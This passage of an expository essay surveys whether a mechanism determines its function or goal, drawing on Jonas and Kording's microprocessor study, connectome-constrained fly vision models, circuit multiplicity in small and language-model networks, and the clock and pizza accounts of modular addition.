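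Most mechanisms also lack labels such as "map" and "score". In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) offer a test for a proposed interpretation. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the system gets only clues about the true state of the world.) The investigator assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. When an input changes the machine's state, the new state's belief must follow from the old belief and the input by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. The machine's actions must also be optimal given those beliefs and some reward function.

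Biehl and Virgo's example is a machine whose internal state is a number m between 0 and 1. It takes one action when m is below 0.1188 and another when m is higher. They interpret m as the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 2. If m is 0 and the machine receives input 1, m changes to 0.25. In the imagined world of this interpretation, the hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2 after the machine acts, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. Bayes' theorem then gives state 1 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, which matches the new value of m, whereas an arbitrary interpretation of m would fail this check.

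Whether a reading passes the test depends only on the machine, not its real surroundings, because beliefs can be consistent without being true. This supports the view that a mechanism at least limits which beliefs and goals one can attribute to it. But the test constrains rewards less directly than beliefs. Nothing inside the machine has to correspond to the reward function, which only has to make the actions optimal. A reading would still pass if every reward were doubled or if differences of potentials were added. The corridor program avoids the ambiguity from potentials because it stores its scores and uses them to choose actions. Whether trained networks contain anything similar would have to be tested by altering their internal states and observing where they go.

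## Reverse engineering of chips and brain circuits

The corridor robot's search program is easy to read because a programmer kept its scores separate from its map. The parts of a brain are not labelled, so neuroscientists try to infer what each one does by recording from cells, damaging them and tracing their connections. It is hard to tell how well these methods work, because nobody knows the right answer for any brain.

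Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods on a computer chip that engineers already understand.

### One chip, three games

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a virtually identical chip ran the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between 3,510 transistors. The resulting diagram is accurate enough for a simulated chip to run the original games.

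Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the behaviours of an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. They knew the chip's complete wiring, could record from every transistor at once and could disable any of them. The chip was also simpler than a brain, with one type of transistor and no randomness.

Engineers describe the chip as a hierarchy. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers (small stores). The addition is done by an adder, which is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

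One method was to damage the chip by forcing its transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, while 1,560 others stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. No transistor in the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that some of the 186 were Donkey Kong transistors. Each belongs to a general-purpose part such as the adder, and the games differ in how they use those parts while starting up. A transistor that carries a 1 into the adder's eighth digit, for example, might matter only to a game that needs such a carry before its first frame. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made a similar complaint about molecular biology in 2002, imagining biologists who shoot metal particles at identical radios and note which damaged parts go with which faults.

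The 1,565 harmless lesions are hard to interpret too. A transistor that a game needs only after the first frame would count as dispensable. Two parts can also back each other up, so that damage shows only when both are lost. *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of models built from the wiring diagrams of nervous systems, classifies neurons partly to catch such cases, because single lesions cannot distinguish neurons that are jointly required from ones that do nothing. It adds that more than one set of neurons is generally sufficient for a behaviour.

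Jonas and Kording also measured how each transistor's rate of switching on varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to certain brightnesses, much as cells in the visual system are. None of the five they show was directly involved in setting the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. Marr had expected roughly this difficulty in recording from single elements of a computer.

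The other methods gave similarly mixed results:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types", including some that store digits and some that invert signals | All the transistors are physically alike |
| Compare the activity of 64 transistors | Pairs are almost unrelated, but the group is far from independent | The interactions are very simple |
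| Average the activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | The registers affect the accumulator, a store for results, but in Pitfall there is no effect in return | The accumulator affects the registers as well |
| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

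Some of these findings are true and potentially useful. Someone who knew digital electronics could make good use of a list of the transistors that store digits, but the methods did not supply that knowledge. Jonas and Kording recognised the clock only by comparing the six patterns with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

They say success would require understanding the system at all three of Marr's levels. By this standard, their results "stayed well short" of a satisfying understanding. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already produced about 1.5 gigabytes a second. In an earlier version with the same title, Jonas and Kording (2016) also wrote that each of Marr's levels allows several plausible solutions at the level below. This is multiple realizability again, not a claim that one mechanism allows several computations.

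Most of what the study looked for, such as registers, decoders and adders, belongs to Marr's lower two levels. It never tried to work out from the chip what a processor is for. A method that cannot find the adder is unlikely to explain why the chip adds, but the study is only indirect evidence about how difficult it is to recover a task.

### Better tools and the missing cartridge

One could reply that the study tested bad tools. Engineers recover the designs of chips from photographs of their layout, and the Visual6502 group identified circuit structures in this way. Someone who expects to find an adder can isolate a likely group of transistors and try every input. A one-bit adder takes two digits and a carry from the previous column, so there are only eight combinations. Given 1, 1 and 0, for instance, it should return 0 and carry 1. The labelling problem that affects an AND gate doesn't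 arise, because a one-bit adder is still a one-bit adder if low voltages stand for 1 instead of high ones.

Jonas and Kording largely accept this point. They write that they could have searched for adders had they known that processors contain them, and that neuroscientists could understand a processor but would not do so with their current approaches. Any engineer would have loaded custom programs onto the chip, but Jonas and Kording ran only the games because experimenters cannot load a custom program into an animal. If the chip had only added numbers, the lesions would have been much more informative.

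So recovery depends heavily on background knowledge, which is not in the mechanism itself. The engineer knows about digital circuits in general but nothing about this particular chip's surroundings, whereas identifying the old adding machine requires knowledge of British money.

The study tests whether researchers can recover a chip's function from its mechanism, not whether the mechanism determines that function. The simulation worked because the wiring, the game program and the starting state determined every frame. Nothing in the experiment suggests that two identical consoles could have behaved differently.

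The processor alone does not determine which game the console plays. The games are on separate memory chips inside cartridges, so one processor can run all three. A cartridge is also hardware, and the game program is a physical pattern inside it, so the processor and cartridge together determine which program runs. If the cartridge is left out, the example seems to support romeostevensit's premise that hardware does not determine the algorithm. A trained network is more like a console with its cartridge inserted, because its trained weights are part of the mechanism. The comparison between chips and algorithms therefore gives little reason to think that a complete network could have more than one goal.

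### Edge detectors that measure curvature

The transistors that seemed to respond to brightness pose a problem similar to a much older one in the study of vision. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that cells in the cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at particular angles than to spots of light. Researchers generally assumed that these cells detect the boundaries of objects. But boundaries are rare in images, and the cells also respond, though less strongly, to gradual changes in brightness.

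In *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained an artificial network to estimate from shading how sharply a surface curves and in which direction. The task relies on gradual changes in shading, like those that help make a ball look round, and has nothing to do with boundaries.

In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) generated 2,000 images of smooth, matte surfaces, varying the curvature, the position and the direction of the light. The network's 122 input units applied the Laplacian of a Gaussian, the filter that Marr attributed to the retina. They were followed by 27 hidden units and 24 output units, which encoded the curvatures and their direction. After about 40,000 image presentations, the outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values.

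Most of the hidden units responded best to bars or edges at a particular angle. Anyone who tested them as Hubel and Wiesel tested the cat's cells would probably have called them edge detectors, although the training images contained no sharp boundaries.

For example, suppose a simplified unit takes the brightness of six points in a row, adds the three values on the right and subtracts the three on the left. A sharp edge with values 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 gives 18, and gradual shading with values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 gives 9. If the next stage discards everything below 12, the unit helps to find edges. If the next stage instead combines the exact number with numbers from other units, the unit can help to measure shading. The unit's inputs and responses are the same in both cases, and only the use of its output differs.

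Lehky and Sejnowski call a unit's outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. Projective fields distinguished hidden units that responded similarly to light. Some units mainly conveyed the direction in which the surface curves most, and others whether it is convex or concave. A few units with circular receptive fields apparently helped to compare the surface's greatest and least curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky found the same kinds of unit each time they retrained the network from different random weights, though the details varied and some units developed no pattern.

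The result is mainly a reason to study more of the mechanism, because onward connections are inside the network and someone with all the weights could trace them. But knowing the task also helped. Lehky and Sejnowski could say that a unit conveyed convexity because they had decided which outputs would represent convex surfaces. An investigator without that information could trace the same connections to the same 24 numbers and still not know that the numbers represented curvature.

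The experiment shows that a preference for edges is weak evidence about what a cell is for. The evidence may be even weaker than the experiment suggests, because any unit that combines a row of circular filters will tend to prefer lines at one angle. Similar units could well appear in networks trained for different purposes. The experiment does not show that cells in the visual cortex measure curvature, and Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing this by showing shaded surfaces to animals.

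Sejnowski and Lehky concluded that modelers should start from both the neurons and the task, so that a model respects the known physiology and also performs a plausible task. Building up from measured neurons works best when researchers already know what a circuit does and have nearly complete data about its physiology. Starting from the task, as Marr and Poggio did with their stereo network, shows one way to solve a problem, but the resulting model is often too general to compare with recordings from cells.

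### Predicting a fly's neurons from wiring and a task

They also warned that a wiring diagram is not enough to specify a circuit, because the electrical properties of the cells matter too. For example, suppose two light sensors sit side by side, both connected to a cell that fires only if their signals arrive together. A spot of light takes 50 milliseconds to pass from one sensor to the other. The left sensor's signal takes 60 milliseconds to reach the cell, and the right sensor's takes 10. When the spot moves right, the signals arrive together and the cell fires. When it moves left, they arrive 100 milliseconds apart and the cell stays silent. If the two delays were swapped, the cell would fire only when the spot moved left, even though the wiring would be the same.

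Researchers can now map every connection in a small brain or brain region (its connectome), but they cannot yet measure the properties of every cell and synapse. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to infer the unmeasured properties by training a model built from the connectome to perform a task.

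Researchers modelled the part of a fruit fly's visual system that detects motion, using the measured connections among 64 types of cell. The model has 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. To keep it manageable, the researchers assumed that all cells of one type share the same properties, and that a connection with ten synapses is twice as strong as one with five between the same two types of cell. This left 734 unknown numbers: the resting voltage and speed of response of each cell type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the wiring, they would have had to estimate well over a million.

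They set these numbers by training the model to estimate how each part of a video was moving. A second, smaller network converted the model's activity into that estimate. This network received the activity at only one instant, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the fly model had to do so.

Lappalainen and colleagues used no recordings of neural activity to build the model, so comparing it with the results of 26 earlier studies was a real test. They trained 50 versions and focused on the ten that performed best. The median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference for light or dark was known from experiments. The models also predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones. They made some errors, such as predicting the wrong response to brief flashes in one cell type that provides input to T5 cells.

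The wiring and the task were both necessary. With the real wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but not their preferred direction of motion. When the researchers trained a model using only information about which types of cell connect, not which individual cells do, its predictions were poor.

Even together, they were not always enough to show how the circuit works. One kind of T4 cell, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 trained models fell into three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion or had no preference. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models that preferred downward motion were less than half a per cent worse than the correct ones. Presumably the second network could learn to read the signals either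 way round. The reversed models also swapped the light and dark preferences of two kinds of cell that send signals to T4c. By measuring T4c's preferred direction, an experimenter could therefore reject the reversed models and also correct the predictions for the two kinds of input cell.

### How much a few recordings add

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how measurements can narrow down the possibilities. They used pairs of artificial networks, in which a "teacher" stood for the real circuit and a "student" had the teacher's wiring but not the properties of its individual neurons. They based two of the teachers on fly circuits, one that controls movement in the larva and one that tracks which way the adult's head is facing.

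Beiran told the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024) that wiring alone often does not determine the activity of networks that perform a given task, but that recordings from a small subset of neurons can make the student network agree with the teacher. The number of neurons an experimenter needs to record depends on how many independent patterns the activity contains, not on the network's size. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that the same approach failed when the student did not have the teacher's wiring.

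This is encouraging for recovery in large brains, but the agreement concerns only activity, and two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions can differ when disturbed. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes this problem in circuits that produce rhythmic movements. Neurons with very different internal properties can fire in equivalent ways when isolated, yet respond unpredictably to the same change in their connections. An investigator who wants to find the mechanism, and not just predict the circuit's usual activity, therefore has to disturb the circuit as well as watch it.

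### Inferring a function from wiring

Sometimes wiring alone suggests what a circuit does. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) used the connections in the fly's optic lobe to predict that six cell types help the fly see shapes. Seung used the connections to estimate which parts of an image would excite each cell, and these estimates suggested that the cells respond to lines at particular angles. Three of the six types send signals to neurons that lead into the central brain, and Seung conjectured that these neurons respond to combinations of lines.

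Seung's analysis goes further than anything Jonas and Kording got from the chip, and it follows the cells' outputs as well as their inputs, as Lehky and Sejnowski recommended. But Seung knew from the start that the wiring belonged to a visual system. Someone given the same diagram without labels could predict that a cell responds to certain combinations of inputs, but not that the inputs were light or that the combination was a line. Experimenters also still need to test Seung's prediction.

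How easily a circuit learns a task might also be a clue that the circuit is for that task. If the fly's wiring learned to detect motion faster than comparable wiring, an investigator might identify a circuit's task by training its wiring on several tasks and seeing which it learned best. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found little sign of such an advantage in Lappalainen and colleagues' model.

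At first the real wiring seemed much better, with an error of 0.514 after five training steps, compared with 0.698 for random wiring. But both networks had started with settings from a model already trained on the real wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same untrained settings, the gap shrank from 0.184 to 0.002, and the random wiring was slightly ahead. Dhiman also tried a stricter comparison that rewired some connections but kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. The errors were again almost equal, at 0.5155 for the real wiring and 0.5172 for the altered versions.

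Dhiman's comparison covers only the first ten steps of training on 12 short stimuli, so the real wiring might still prove better later. The stricter test also left at least two thirds of the original wiring in place, since each of its 250,000 swaps affected two of about 1.5 million connections. The result doesn't contradict the successful predictions of neural activity, because wiring could determine how a circuit solves a task without making the task quicker to learn. But it does remove what looked like a quick way to infer a circuit's task from its wiring.

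### What the task contributed

Lappalainen and colleagues used a motion-detection task in place of measurements that nobody could make. If experimenters could measure all 734 of the model's parameters, they could run the model without assuming that it was for detecting motion, then show it moving edges and see how its cells responded.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this interpretation. Lappalainen and colleagues trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to reproduce their activity from the wiring and the task alone. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the median correlation between the real and predicted responses was 0.85. With 80%, it fell to 0.38, because training had more unknown connection strengths to get wrong. Adding noisy estimates of these strengths, which left less to be inferred from the task, raised the correlation above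 0.9 at every density.

To show that a complete mechanism leaves the goal open, a study would need two circuits that match in every neuron, connection and numerical setting but differ in their task. None of these studies compares such a pair. The models that got T4c right and the ones that reversed it had the same wiring but different settings, so they were different mechanisms. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's teacher and student networks whose activity differed were also different mechanisms. Artificial networks are better suited to this question because researchers can read every weight and, in small networks, count the algorithms that fit.

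Complete measurements of the fly's motion circuit would show that T4c responds when a bright edge moves upwards across the eye, but not whether the fly uses that signal to steady its flight, to avoid an approaching object, or both. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion because earlier research had linked the circuit to it, and they note that it is only one of many things the visual system computes. Researchers could partly answer the question by following the signal through the rest of the brain to the muscles. If the signal made the fly beat its wings harder whenever it began to sink, they would have good evidence that the circuit helps the fly stay level. All of that evidence would come from inside the fly, except the knowledge that a fly rises when it beats its wings harder.

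## How many algorithms fit one small network

Neuroscientists who cannot explain a fly's circuit can hope that more measurements would help. Researchers who study a small artificial network can already measure everything in it, and they usually chose its training task. They can therefore test whether the weights determine which *algorithm* the network uses, which is a weaker claim than that the weights determine its goal.

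In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

A network can build XOR from simpler gates in several ways. One algorithm computes OR and NAND (which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1), then checks whether both results are 1. Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether at least one of them is 1. Both give the right answer for all four possible inputs, so an investigator has to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

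### Circuits, interpretations and swaps

Researchers look for a network's algorithm in two main ways. Some begin with a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour of the whole. To test a candidate, they remove everything else and check whether the remaining units still give the right answers. To interpret the circuit, they then choose a cut-off for each unit, count activity above it as 1 and activity below it as 0, and ask which logic gate the unit matches. An interpretation is valid if every unit behaves like the gate assigned to it on the signals it receives.

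Others begin with a proposed algorithm, look for units that hold its intermediate results, and test for causal alignment. Suppose an investigator thinks that the XOR network uses OR and NAND, and that one hidden unit holds the result of OR. With inputs 1 and 0, both gates give 1, so the output is 1. The investigator runs the network on these inputs again, but replaces the activity of the supposed OR unit with its activity for inputs 0 and 0. In the algorithm, OR would now be 0 and NAND would still be 1, so the output should change to 0. Alignment is perfect if the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for every intermediate result and for all 16 pairings of an input to run with an input to copy activity from.

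In the XOR network, 85 different circuits computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. For the second method, Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both aligned perfectly. They found 159 minimal mappings, which are non-redundant assignments of the algorithms' intermediate results to units.

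When the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The interpretation counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Among the networks where the searches found anything, none had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

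Training a network to compute more gates at once, however, lowered both counts up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. A network that computes more gates presumably has fewer units to spare for each one. Since most useful networks do many things, the XOR example may exaggerate the problem. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

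### What the rival explanations disagree about

For one circuit in a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid interpretations. In half of them the first hidden unit computes NAND. In the other half it computes NOR, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Everything depends on the cut-off:

| Inputs | Unit's activity | Cut-off at −0.003 (NAND) | Cut-off at 0.321 (NOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
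| both 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one of each | between the cut-offs | 1 | 0 |
| both 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The unit has three levels of activity, depending on how many of its inputs are 1, like Shagrir's gate with three ranges of voltage. An investigator who allows only two values has to merge two of the levels, and so has to choose between NAND and NOR. Allowing three values would avoid that choice.

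The 24 interpretations also use only six different sets of cut-offs. Interpretations that share a set give each unit the same value on every input, and differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of signals that never occurs. In one interpretation, for instance, the output unit is on whenever a particular hidden unit is off. In another, a second hidden unit must also be on. The second unit is always on when the first is off, so the two gates always give the same output.

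Causal alignment was more selective. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and only four aligned perfectly. Two are "both OR and NAND" and "neither AND nor NOR". These assign opposite values to the same units, so swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one into the other. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and they add a redundant check to the first two.

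The swaps therefore left much less doubt about this network than the number of interpretations suggests. The location of OR remained ambiguous, because either of two hidden units could fill that role. This looks like duplication inside the network, which a complete account of the mechanism could include.

### Stricter and looser tests

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses to their results. One is to stop expecting a single explanation and accept any that lets an engineer predict and control the network. Another is to prefer the simplest circuit, but they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out, or about combining several kinds of evidence. They also allow that a unique explanation may be unattainable.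 Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that posit different things and make the same predictions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the opposite view. They argue that a network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of the computations it performs on the representations it has learned. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. Many of the 85 XOR circuits would presumably fail this test, because removing units usually changes the activity of the units that remain. However, the more closely an explanation has to match the activity, the more it resembles a copy of the network and the less it explains.

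Loosening the test can make it worthless. An algorithm's intermediate result may be spread over many units, so investigators often use a mathematical map to translate the network's activity into the algorithm's terms before swapping anything. The map is usually restricted to be linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network aligns perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

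Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models, which predict the next word of a text. In one standard exercise, a model completes a sentence such as "Ann and Tom went to lunch, and Tom gave the bill to" with the right name. They achieved 100% alignment between an algorithm for this exercise and models with random weights, which had learned nothing. If each input leaves a distinct pattern of activity, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from the pattern and assign whatever value the algorithm requires, so the investigator credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

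As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect alignment. So the complexity of the map is probably informative, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear maps means assuming that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it in other ways.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but several studies from 2026 compared many circuits for one behaviour. Their conclusions conflict on whether the differences between circuits matter.

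Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, concluded that different circuits mostly do not implement different mechanisms. They studied five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights on a copying task. After A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again, the model should predict D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran an automated circuit search three times for each model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

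In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections, but two from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the search. Connections that the search selected for only one band also improved accuracy on the other bands, by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections selected in at least three of the five conditions gave almost the full accuracy. When the researchers copied internal activity from a run with one band's words into a run with another's, these models' answers followed the copied activity at least 94% of the time.

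As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks that did use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. This makes their negative result informative, though the tests could have missed very small effects or specialisation inside a single component.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analyst's choices and reached a less comfortable conclusion. An analyst looking for a circuit must decide, among other things, how to disable connections, how to score the result and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small, an older language model, using the exercise with names. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of where in the model the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

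Among the 7,561 combinations that produced a statement, 73.2% of pairs disagreed. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers. Circuit size explains much of this disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, against 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The method does better than chance, but two competent analysts could still report different locations.

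Mahale also disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. If they were, they should get the same examples right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But about a third of Mahale's circuits had just ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate size were right only about half the time. Circuits that barely perform a task would be expected to fail on different examples. For accurate circuits, kappa depends on only a few errors.

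The two studies may conflict less on this point than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits had average accuracies between 88% and 96%, and at those accuracies, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. The tests that moved connections and activity between bands are better evidence.

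Alternatives also appear among individual units. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked three small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and set them to the activity they have when the model is asked only who the main character is. This usually made the model prefer "Simba".

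Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 units. A few units were often enough to change the model's answer. Two subsets with no units in common could each change it in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for the second and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a modest preference for the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where the preference was stronger. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but it is plausible, since many different units can have a small effect, and a small effect is enough when the preference is modest.

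In a separate experiment on capital cities, the result depended on how Yavuz intervened. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random units to zero barely changed it. But replacing the selected units' activity with their activity for other capitals also had almost no effect. The model needed these units' nearly constant activity to answer, but Yavuz found no sign that this activity carried information about a particular city. An analyst who had tried only the first intervention might have concluded that the units represented Paris.

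Narrower questions can have definite answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the exercise with names. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. The five models they examined had the same design and training recipe but different random starting points. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was enough. GPT-2 small, with almost the same accuracy, needed three heads. These results depend on how often a swap has to succeed before a set counts as sufficient. With a stricter threshold, some of the five models also needed three heads. But once an analyst has stated the threshold, the model's weights determine the answer.

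### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers often find that a network trained on modular addition, the task of the small network that adds on a dial, places the numbers around a circle. Their accounts of what the network does next seemed to conflict at first, but later research moved towards agreement.

In the first account, the network works like a clock. On a 12-hour dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, so the hand points to 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one circle would be imprecise because the neighbours of the right answer also score highly. So the network repeats the addition on several circles that turn at different speeds, or frequencies.

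In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a different algorithm that they called the pizza. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210 degrees, and doubling that angle gives 420, the sum of the two original angles. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other frequencies. The 23-position network has the same weakness, because the factor in its formula that depends on the difference between the inputs is the square of the midpoint's distance from the centre.

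Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes in a network's design determined whether it learned the "clock" algorithm or the "pizza" algorithm, and that one network could contain both. This seemed to show that networks trained on the same task and data could learn quite different algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a more abstract algorithm that covers both. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, under which certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

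A hidden unit can narrow down the answer in a similar way. On a dial with 66 positions, a wave that repeats 11 times has the same height at numbers six apart, so its height depends only on the remainder after division by 6. On a dial with 67 positions, the wave has nearly the same height at numbers six apart. McCracken and colleagues call a group of numbers with similar heights an approximate coset. Each unit picks out a group that contains the answer, and units with different frequencies pick out different groups. Adding their signals gives the right answer the highest score.

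They call this an abstract algorithm because it leaves the details open, just as a programmer can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. It doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. The agreement therefore came partly from describing the mechanism in less detail.

But the new account is still a claim about the algorithm, since it covers much more than the fact that the network adds. A lookup table would add correctly without fitting the account. The account predicts that networks with more than one hidden layer, or with learned representations of the input numbers, need a number of frequencies that grows only with the logarithm of the dial's size. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for dials of many sizes.

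A later paper by several of the same researchers also reached agreement, this time by looking at the mechanism more closely. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They grouped the first-layer units that shared a frequency and plotted each group's joint activity for every pair of inputs. In both networks the points formed a flat disc, as they should if the network takes midpoints, so the supposed clock network was using the pizza algorithm too.

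A network that received its two numbers side by side, without first adding their representations, produced a torus (the shape of a ring doughnut) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues note that the disc is a projection of the torus, so both belong to one family of shapes, but the two are still distinct at this level of detail.

A better description of the mechanism ended the dispute about the clock, but bringing in the remaining network required some abstraction. Neither step relied on how the sums would be used. The researchers did rely on knowing the function, since they coloured their plots by the correct sum and expected a network to treat its two inputs equally because a + b equals b + a.

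The function may also explain why so many networks learn circles. According to *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), a general theory of networks that sort inputs into classes predicts that the 23 answers on a dial would spread over 22 dimensions. Networks that learn modular addition arrange the answers in a circle, which needs only two dimensions and preserves the order of the dial.

Hu and colleagues see a similar pattern in language models, where an algorithm can stay much the same during training while the components that carry it out change. They suggest looking for the level of description that stays stable. This is sensible advice, but stability cannot be the only aim, because the most stable description of networks that compute the same function is the function itself.

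### From algorithm to objective

The XOR network computes XOR under all 45,543 interpretations, so its function is clear even if we do not know which gates it uses. Uncertainty about the gates also does not affect the network's task, such as controlling a staircase light, because knowing the gates would not tell us the task. The training objective was the same whichever interpretation is best.

A represented goal is different, because it is part of the algorithm. One account of a network might therefore include a goal while an equally good account does not, as with the two imagined groupings of the CoinRun network's activity. None of these studies found such a case, but they were unlikely to, because the networks they examined add, copy words or answer questions.

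A variation on the corridor robot shows how a case might arise. Suppose the robot receives its destination, one of the five positions, as an input. One program stores the destination and searches for a route. Another uses a table with 25 rows, one for each combination of position and destination, and its only internal state is the number of the current row. In the first program, an investigator can copy the stored destination from one run into another and see the robot change course. The same swap is possible in the second program if the investigator translates row numbers into positions and destinations. If the rows are in a regular order, the translation is simple arithmetic, and it seems fair to say that the row number contains the destination. If the order is jumbled, the translation needs its own 25-row table, and it is unclear whether the destination was in the program or only in the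 investigator's table.

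## Explaining networks from the task they were trained on

An investigator who cannot tell from a network's internals whether it contains a goal can start from its training objective, which people chose and usually recorded. Cognitive scientists have long explained minds by starting from the problem a mind has to solve, and several groups have now tried the same approach on networks.

### From a problem to a prediction

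The psychologist John Anderson called the method rational analysis in a 1990 book, *The Adaptive Character of Thought*. The analyst states the problem a system faces, works out the best solution, and predicts that the system's behavior will roughly match it, all without needing to look inside the system.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give an example from biology. Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. It needs a good memory for places to do this, so it should do better on tests of spatial memory than a related bird that relies less on buried seeds. Balda and Kamil found in 1989 that nutcrackers outperformed scrub jays.

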